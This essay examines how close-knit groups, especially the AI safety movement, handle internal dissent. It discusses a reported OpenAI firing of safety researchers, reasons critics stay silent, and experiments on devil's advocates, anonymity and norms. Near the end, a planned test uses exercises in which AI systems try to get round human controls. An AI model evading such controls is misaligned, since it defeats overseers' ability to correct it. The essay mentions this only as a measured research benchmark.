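Stop AI publicised an embarrassing accusation against one of its own founders, unlike the fused party supporters who were more willing to hide a politician's wrongdoing. It had strong reasons to do so, since it is committed to non-violence and silence could have endangered people. The group also seems to have lost one of its more extreme members, not a moderate. Pause AI responded similarly to a different attack, saying that it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all other violence, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

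In the second case, OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. As the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

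The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts don't settle who is right. It would help to know exactly what the researchers shared, what the rules said, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar disclosures by people who hadn't raised concerns. Colleagues might become more cautious even if the company's account is accurate, because they can't easily tell which conversations are safe.

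### Why might critics keep quiet?

The OpenAI dispute shows how an employer could silence people without relying on friendship or ceremony. A former employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched OpenAI's research papers for unflattering implications. Another former researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Such pressure discourages warnings about AI, but it doesn't explain why anyone would hesitate to say the danger is exaggerated, since an AI company might welcome that claim.

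Dependence on a few funders better explains why people might keep quiet about their doubts. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to work on navigating transformative AI. A researcher at a small charity may worry that an essay doubting the danger will cost her the next grant. Cremer and Kemp's reviewers described this fear. Nobody has shown that a critic lost funding, but the fear could keep people quiet even if it is mistaken.

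Friendship and housing are harder to separate from bonding. Someone who shares a house with colleagues may keep her doubts to herself because she fears losing her home, doesn't want to hurt people she loves, or experiences an attack on the group as an attack on herself. Only the last reason is close to identity fusion.

Members may also defer to experts. Several people in the FAR.AI interviews worried about this, and one suspected that many members defer without realising it. But deference can be reasonable, especially before someone acts alone. Suppose ten researchers all know a dangerous fact, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* considers how people in such situations should allow for others' differing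 judgments. Its argument is a reason for them to hold back from acting, but much less of a reason to hide their disagreement, unless the disagreement itself contains dangerous information. Cremer and Kemp complained that the movement was too quick to use dangerous information as an excuse.

Finally, some criticism is weak. If most objections to the core claim are mistaken or familiar, people with good judgment will reject most of them, and members who have looked into them will have little to add. This explanation may be true, even though it favors the community.

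These explanations predict different things, so researchers could test them against one another.

| Explanation for silence | What would support it over bonding |
|---|---|
| Employers | People speak up soon after leaving a company, while keeping the same friends |
| Few funders | People criticise more once they have secure money from outside the field |
| Fear of losing friends or housing | People criticise much more when they can do so anonymously |
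| Deference to experts | People report more doubt when asked for their own view before they hear the experts' |
| Weak criticism | Informed outsiders who don't know the judges' verdicts also rate the rejected criticisms as poor |

Bonding would be the better explanation if strongly fused members were quieter, or harsher on critics, than less fused members with similar jobs, funding, friendships and opinions about AI. The comparison has to include opinions because strong opinions predicted biased deletion of comments about as well as fusion did. Researchers would also have to ask separately about tactics, institutions and the core claim.

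## What helps a close group keep its critics?

A remedy helps only if it addresses the reason members stay quiet. An anonymous form might help a member who fears losing her friends, but not one who has deferred to experts for so long that she has no doubts of her own to report. Few groups would want to weaken the bond, because members value it for its own sake. Most remedies therefore aim to keep the bond from reducing dissent, or to keep reduced dissent from making error correction worse.

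### Norms that favour criticism

Psychologists often test group decisions with a "hidden profile", a problem that members can solve only by telling one another what they know. Suppose three people must choose between two job candidates. All three know the same three strengths of candidate B. Candidate A has six strengths, but each person has read about a different two. Everyone therefore starts out preferring B by three strengths to two, although the group's combined knowledge favors A by six to three. People tend to discuss what they all already know, so groups usually choose B.

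Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001), in *Quality of decision making and group norms*, gave groups a task of this kind after establishing a norm of either consensus or critical thought. In both studies, the critical norm improved the groups' decisions and the consensus norm didn't. Groups with the consensus norm valued information that everyone shared more highly, which helps explain why they did worse. In the second study, the norms made no difference to people who decided alone, so the critical norm seems to have changed how members dealt with one another rather than how carefully each one thought.

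Other experiments had similar results. Fortune (2015) describes some in which people told to "get along" disclosed much less of what they knew than people told to think critically. *Normative interventions, emergent cognition and decision rationality* reports that changing the norms improved reasoning in 40 established groups and, in a further study, the decisions of groups of managers. The established groups matter because most experiments use strangers, who have no friendships to protect.

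It's less clear that a few words at the start of a meeting would have a lasting effect. In *Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie's Wiser*, a review of a book on group decisions, Collins is sceptical about "priming" people to think critically, since many findings on priming have held up badly. A norm that members see colleagues follow every week will probably last longer than an instruction.

Critical norms act mainly on the second link, and they may be especially useful to close groups because devoted members follow norms more faithfully. In *The Impact of Individualist and Collectivist Group Norms*, Hornsey, Jetten and colleagues (2006) told participants that their group prized either individualism or collectivism, then asked them to evaluate a member who agreed or disagreed with the group. Under the collectivist norm, people preferred the member who agreed. Under the individualist norm, this preference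 was weaker among those who identified strongly with the group. The result held in a second experiment that didn't reveal what the dissenter thought, so participants weren't just reacting to a particular opinion.

These experiments were small, with 113 and 87 people, and the preference for agreement weakened but did not reverse. They suggest that a strong identity can support criticism if criticism is part of the identity. A devoted member of a group that admires independent thinkers can show loyalty by disagreeing. Jetten (2002) noted that such people may behave as individualists because they are conforming.

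However, people who criticise because their group expects it may criticise only what the group allows. Members of the Democratic Workers Party criticised one another all day but never questioned the leader's doctrines. A group can likewise praise dissent in general but punish anyone who questions its core claim.

*Norm violators as threats and opportunities* (Levine and Marques, 2016) introduces a collection that includes two studies that make this more plausible. In one, members wanted to exclude a person who broke the group's norms when they thought that person had undermined the group's essence. In the other, people who had gone along with something morally dubious rejected a rebel who refused to, largely because they imagined the rebel reproaching them. Someone who tells an AI safety group that the danger isn't real might provoke both reactions, since she disputes the group's reason to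 exist and implies that her colleagues have wasted years of work.

*Whether groups value agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus* (Mellody, 2025) offers indirect evidence from a Reddit forum where users judge who behaved badly in a stranger's quarrel. Dissenting comments scored 28% higher than agreeing ones when the consensus was of average strength, but had no advantage when it was very strong. Longer comments, which usually explain more, also scored higher while opinion was unsettled, but dissenters gained almost nothing from writing more once the consensus was very strong. Users didn't penalise dissent even then, and their judgements of strangers' quarrels aren't beliefs that hold the forum together. Still, a group that welcomes criticism of its tactics may not welcome criticism of claims that nearly all its members accept.

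A group can check how widely it welcomes criticism by comparing what happens to people who question its tactics with what happens to equally careful people who question its core claim. If the first group get invited to speak and promoted while the second drift away, the group welcomes a narrower range of criticism than it thinks.

Critics can also make themselves easier to hear. Levine and Marques describe an experiment in which newcomers suggested a new strategy to a team. Those who expected to stay permanently were more persuasive when they called the team "we" rather than "you". Such wording doesn't slow the group down, but relying on critics' tact leaves the work of being heard to the people with the most to lose.

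### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Critical norms can't help much if everyone agrees. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested how much real disagreement improves a decision. They required 135 groups of three to choose unanimously among four job candidates, one of whom was clearly the best given all the information.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
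|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and at least one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer, although that comparison only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044). One dissenter helped about as much as three members with three different favourites. Groups that disagreed brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 54% in groups that agreed. Members of one unanimous group said whom they preferred, found that they agreed and chose him without exchanging any information.

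This is direct evidence for the third link, which the chanting experiment did not test. The groups that disagreed also took longer, talking for about 26 minutes instead of 15. A 1985 hidden-profile experiment had found no benefit from disagreement, but its method of producing disagreement worked poorly.

The result may not carry over fully to a core claim, because the participants knew that a correct answer existed and that they had the information to find it. An AI safety group can't be sure of either when it discusses its main question. In Stasser and Stewart's *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), 67% of groups discussing a murder mystery identified the culprit when told that they had enough evidence to do so, compared with 35% of groups told that they didn't. Jarrett (2009), in *How to improve group decision making*, reports a similar pattern from a meta-analysis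 of 72 studies, in which groups did better when they were solving a problem with a correct answer than when they were seeking a consensus.

A group with no dissenters can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against its own view. The Catholic Church created such a post in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that such role-playing works as well as real disagreement, and she describes two experiments on it in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

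In the first experiment, participants sat at a partitioned table and discussed an injury case by computer. All favoured fairly low compensation, under $150,000. The experimenters had written every message that a participant received from the others. In some groups, one member argued for a much higher sum, apparently because she believed in it. In others, she made exactly the same arguments after the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter then thought about both sides of the case, while those who faced the devil's advocate thought of more arguments for the view they already held.

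The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates. The groups didn't know what the first advocate believed. They knew that the second disagreed with the case she was making, and that the third agreed with it. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, groups with a sincere dissenter produced more solutions and more creative ones, but groups with an advocate did not, even when she agreed with her case.

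The "sincere" dissenter was also working for the experimenters and typing from a script. Her dissent helped because the others believed she had chosen to speak, not because her arguments were special. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part because they can't hope to change her mind. If so, a critic who answers an official call for objections, as entrants to the 2022 criticism contest did, may lose some influence even though she means what she writes.

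The two experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not whether groups made correct decisions, and the evidence on decisions is more favorable to devil's advocates. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck cite two reviews which concluded that formal techniques of this kind improve group decisions, but they note that the techniques also add structure to the discussion, which may explain the improvement. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found in an experiment with 201 employees and managers that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their preference.

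Real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three make a series of investment decisions. Groups became less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. This suggests that the role helps a group discuss disagreement that already exists but can't replace it.

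A more laborious version may work better. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about them. She thinks this comes close to real dissent, because people who do it properly start to see the drawbacks for themselves. One firm's habit is weak evidence, and several days is a long time to spend on each decision, but it seems reasonable for a belief that a group revisits once a year.

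### Anonymity, outside review and psychological safety

An anonymous channel acts on the second link by protecting doubters from their colleagues' disapproval. It would suit people like those who thanked Cremer and Kemp in private but wouldn't put their names to the paper. Nemeth's experiments point to a weakness, though. If conviction makes people listen, readers may take an unsigned objection less seriously, since they can't tell whether the writer believes it, knows the subject or will be around to answer them. Anonymity can also reduce trust when members start guessing who wrote what.

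Anonymity doesn't reliably free people from a group's influence. Some research on online discussion suggests that people who can't see one another may follow the group's norms more closely, because they think of themselves as members rather than individuals. An anonymous forum in a group that prizes agreement could therefore produce mostly agreement. Anonymity seems more useful for finding out how many members have doubts than for debating those doubts.

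Outside reviewers act on the third link. They can find a mistake even if every member stays silent, because they have no place in the group to lose. The cases already described offer some support, including the statisticians ACT UP's members could consult and the contest entrant who corrected GiveWell's estimates. LIGO's fake signal tested a group in a similar way without bringing in outsiders.

In all of these cases, somebody could check a calculation or data. A reviewer of a broad claim about the future has much less to check, so her conclusion will depend more on what she already believed. This makes the choice of reviewer very important, and a group that picks and pays its own critics can easily pick mild ones. To avoid this, the group could let a past critic choose the reviewer, pay the fee in advance and promise to publish whatever she writes. Reviewers also need weeks to learn the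 subject and may need to see confidential work. Members tend to accept criticism less readily from outsiders, so a review is more likely to have an effect if a respected member presents its best points.

Psychological safety is members' belief that nobody will punish them for speaking up. In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) ran a randomised trial on it with over 1,000 teams and 7,000 employees at a global healthcare company. They encouraged managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings with their staff and varied the topic. In a later version of the paper, they report that meetings about employees' psychological needs increased psychological safety. They also found that teams whose members felt safe voicing ideas tended to be more innovative, perform better and keep their members, but this finding is only a correlation.

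This is unusually good evidence that managers can make people feel safer, because the teams were real and were randomly assigned a kind of meeting. It also suggests that closeness and candour can grow together, since a boss who asks how someone is coping presumably strengthens the relationship. But feeling safe to suggest a better rota is very different from feeling safe to say that the organisation has no reason to exist. People can also feel safe because they agree with everyone. The meetings mostly take up managers' time, about two hours a week for a manager who meets each of eight staff for half an hour every fortnight.

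### Lowering the price of disagreement

Feeling safe is little help to someone who really would lose her job or home. The invented member who would lose 20 points by leaving her group stayed silent because speaking up was worth −0.2 to her and silence was worth 0. Either of two changes would make her speak. If the risk that the group expels her fell from 20% to 10%, and the chance that it ignores her rose by the same amount, speaking up would be worth 1.4. If the risk stayed at 20% but she would lose only 15 points by leaving, speaking up would be worth 0.8.

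If she lost nothing by leaving, she would leave. A group that wants to keep its critics should therefore first protect them inside the group, and also make leaving bearable. The numbers are made up, but this order of priorities holds across a wide range of values.

A housemate's lease shouldn't depend on her job, and she shouldn't have to believe the core claim to keep a job she can do without believing it. An accountant or a programmer can doubt that AI is dangerous and still do excellent work for a safety institute. A researcher whose whole task is to reduce the danger is in a harder position, because no charity can keep paying someone indefinitely to solve a problem she thinks doesn't exist. The charity could promise her six months' pay while she looks for another job. If 30 people earn £50,000 each, one such departure a year would add £25,000 to a payroll of £1.5 million, or about 1.7%.

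Friendship is harder to arrange, because a group can't order its members to stay fond of someone. But it can leave them enough free evenings to keep friends elsewhere, and it can let people leave without disgrace. The Democratic Workers Party made members shun an expelled founder, which showed them how they could expect to be treated themselves. Inviting former members to the annual party shows current members that they would still be welcome if they left. These measures act on the second link, and the case for them rests on such histories and on reasoning about incentives, so it is weaker than the case for critical norms. They also reduce trust. When members can leave easily, their staying is weaker evidence of loyalty, and the group may have to protect dangerous information with formal rules instead.

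Stating beliefs in advance, with conditions for abandoning them, acts on the third and fourth links. Error correction then depends less on whether anyone is brave enough to raise the subject, because the date is already set. But the conditions must bear on the core claim, since a group can drop a dated prediction, as Dorothy Martin's did, and keep the belief behind it. The method is weakest here for AI risk, because even one of the best questions from the 2023 forecasting project would have narrowed a typical disagreement only slightly.

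A strict rule for when to give up a belief might make a group abandon a true one because of a single fluke, while a loose rule leaves room for excuses. It's safer to write down in advance how far a result should shift the group's confidence in a claim than to promise to give up the claim.

### A ceremony and a review for thirty people

The main claim of a hypothetical 30-person research group is that AI systems become harder to control as they become more capable. The group wants to hold a ceremony and review the claim every year. Six members privately think the claim is only 10% likely to be true and the other 24 think it is 60% likely, so the average is 50%, but nobody knows this yet.

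The group holds the ceremony in December and the review in May, because people who had chanted the same words were less likely to share what they knew a few minutes later. The December songs are about friendship, grief and hard work. They leave out the group's main claim, as Raymond Arnold prefers for Solstice, so that a doubter can sing them honestly. Attendance is optional and nobody records who comes. Somebody tells the story of a criticism that changed the group's mind that year, and the critic gets the loudest applause of the evening. Former members come too, including one who left because she stopped believing the claim. The evening may be a little blander than one that dwelt on the danger.

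The review takes eight hours of each member's time.

| When | What members do | Hours each |
|---|---|---|
| March | Send a private estimate, with reasons, to someone outside the group | 1 |
| April | Read two papers against the claim, one by an outsider who rejects it and one by a member who doubts it | 2 |
| May | Discuss the papers, then send a second private estimate | 5 |

The total is 240 hours, about 0.5% of the group's working year if each person works 1,700 hours. The outsider who collects the estimates publishes the numbers but paraphrases the reasons, because members of a group of 30 would recognise one another's writing.

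The private estimates are worth collecting. If each of the six doubters had a 10% chance of speaking up at an ordinary meeting, there would be about a 53% chance that none of them did. If each had an 80% chance of answering a private form honestly, the group could expect to learn of about five. Once members know that several colleagues have doubts, one of them may be willing to write the second paper under her own name. If nobody volunteers, the group should ask another outsider instead of appointing a devil's advocate.

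In May, members discuss the evidence before giving their own verdicts, since groups tend to share more information when they don't begin by comparing preferences. If members split at random into six tables of five, each table would have a 30% chance of having no doubter, so the people who wrote the two papers move from table to table.

The group also agrees on a test. It chooses a fixed set of exercises in which AI systems try to get round human controls, and predicts that in three years the newest systems will succeed more often than today's. Members put the chance of this at 80% if their claim is true and 40% if it is false. If the prediction fails, someone who gave the claim a 50% chance should lower that to 25%, because failure is three times as likely if the claim is false (60% against 20%). Agreeing on these figures beforehand makes it harder to explain the failure away.

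Anyone who leaves gives a final estimate, which the group keeps on record. If three of the six doubters left, the average among those remaining would rise from 50% to about 54% without anybody changing their mind, and the group could see from the record that the departures caused the rise.

The group can also use the first review to choose which remedy to try next. If six people report doubts on the form and only one mentions them in May, members are keeping quiet, and the group should make it safer to speak up and reduce what critics stand to lose. If nobody reports doubts on the form either, another channel for dissent won't help, and the group would need more outside reviewers or recruits who don't already agree.
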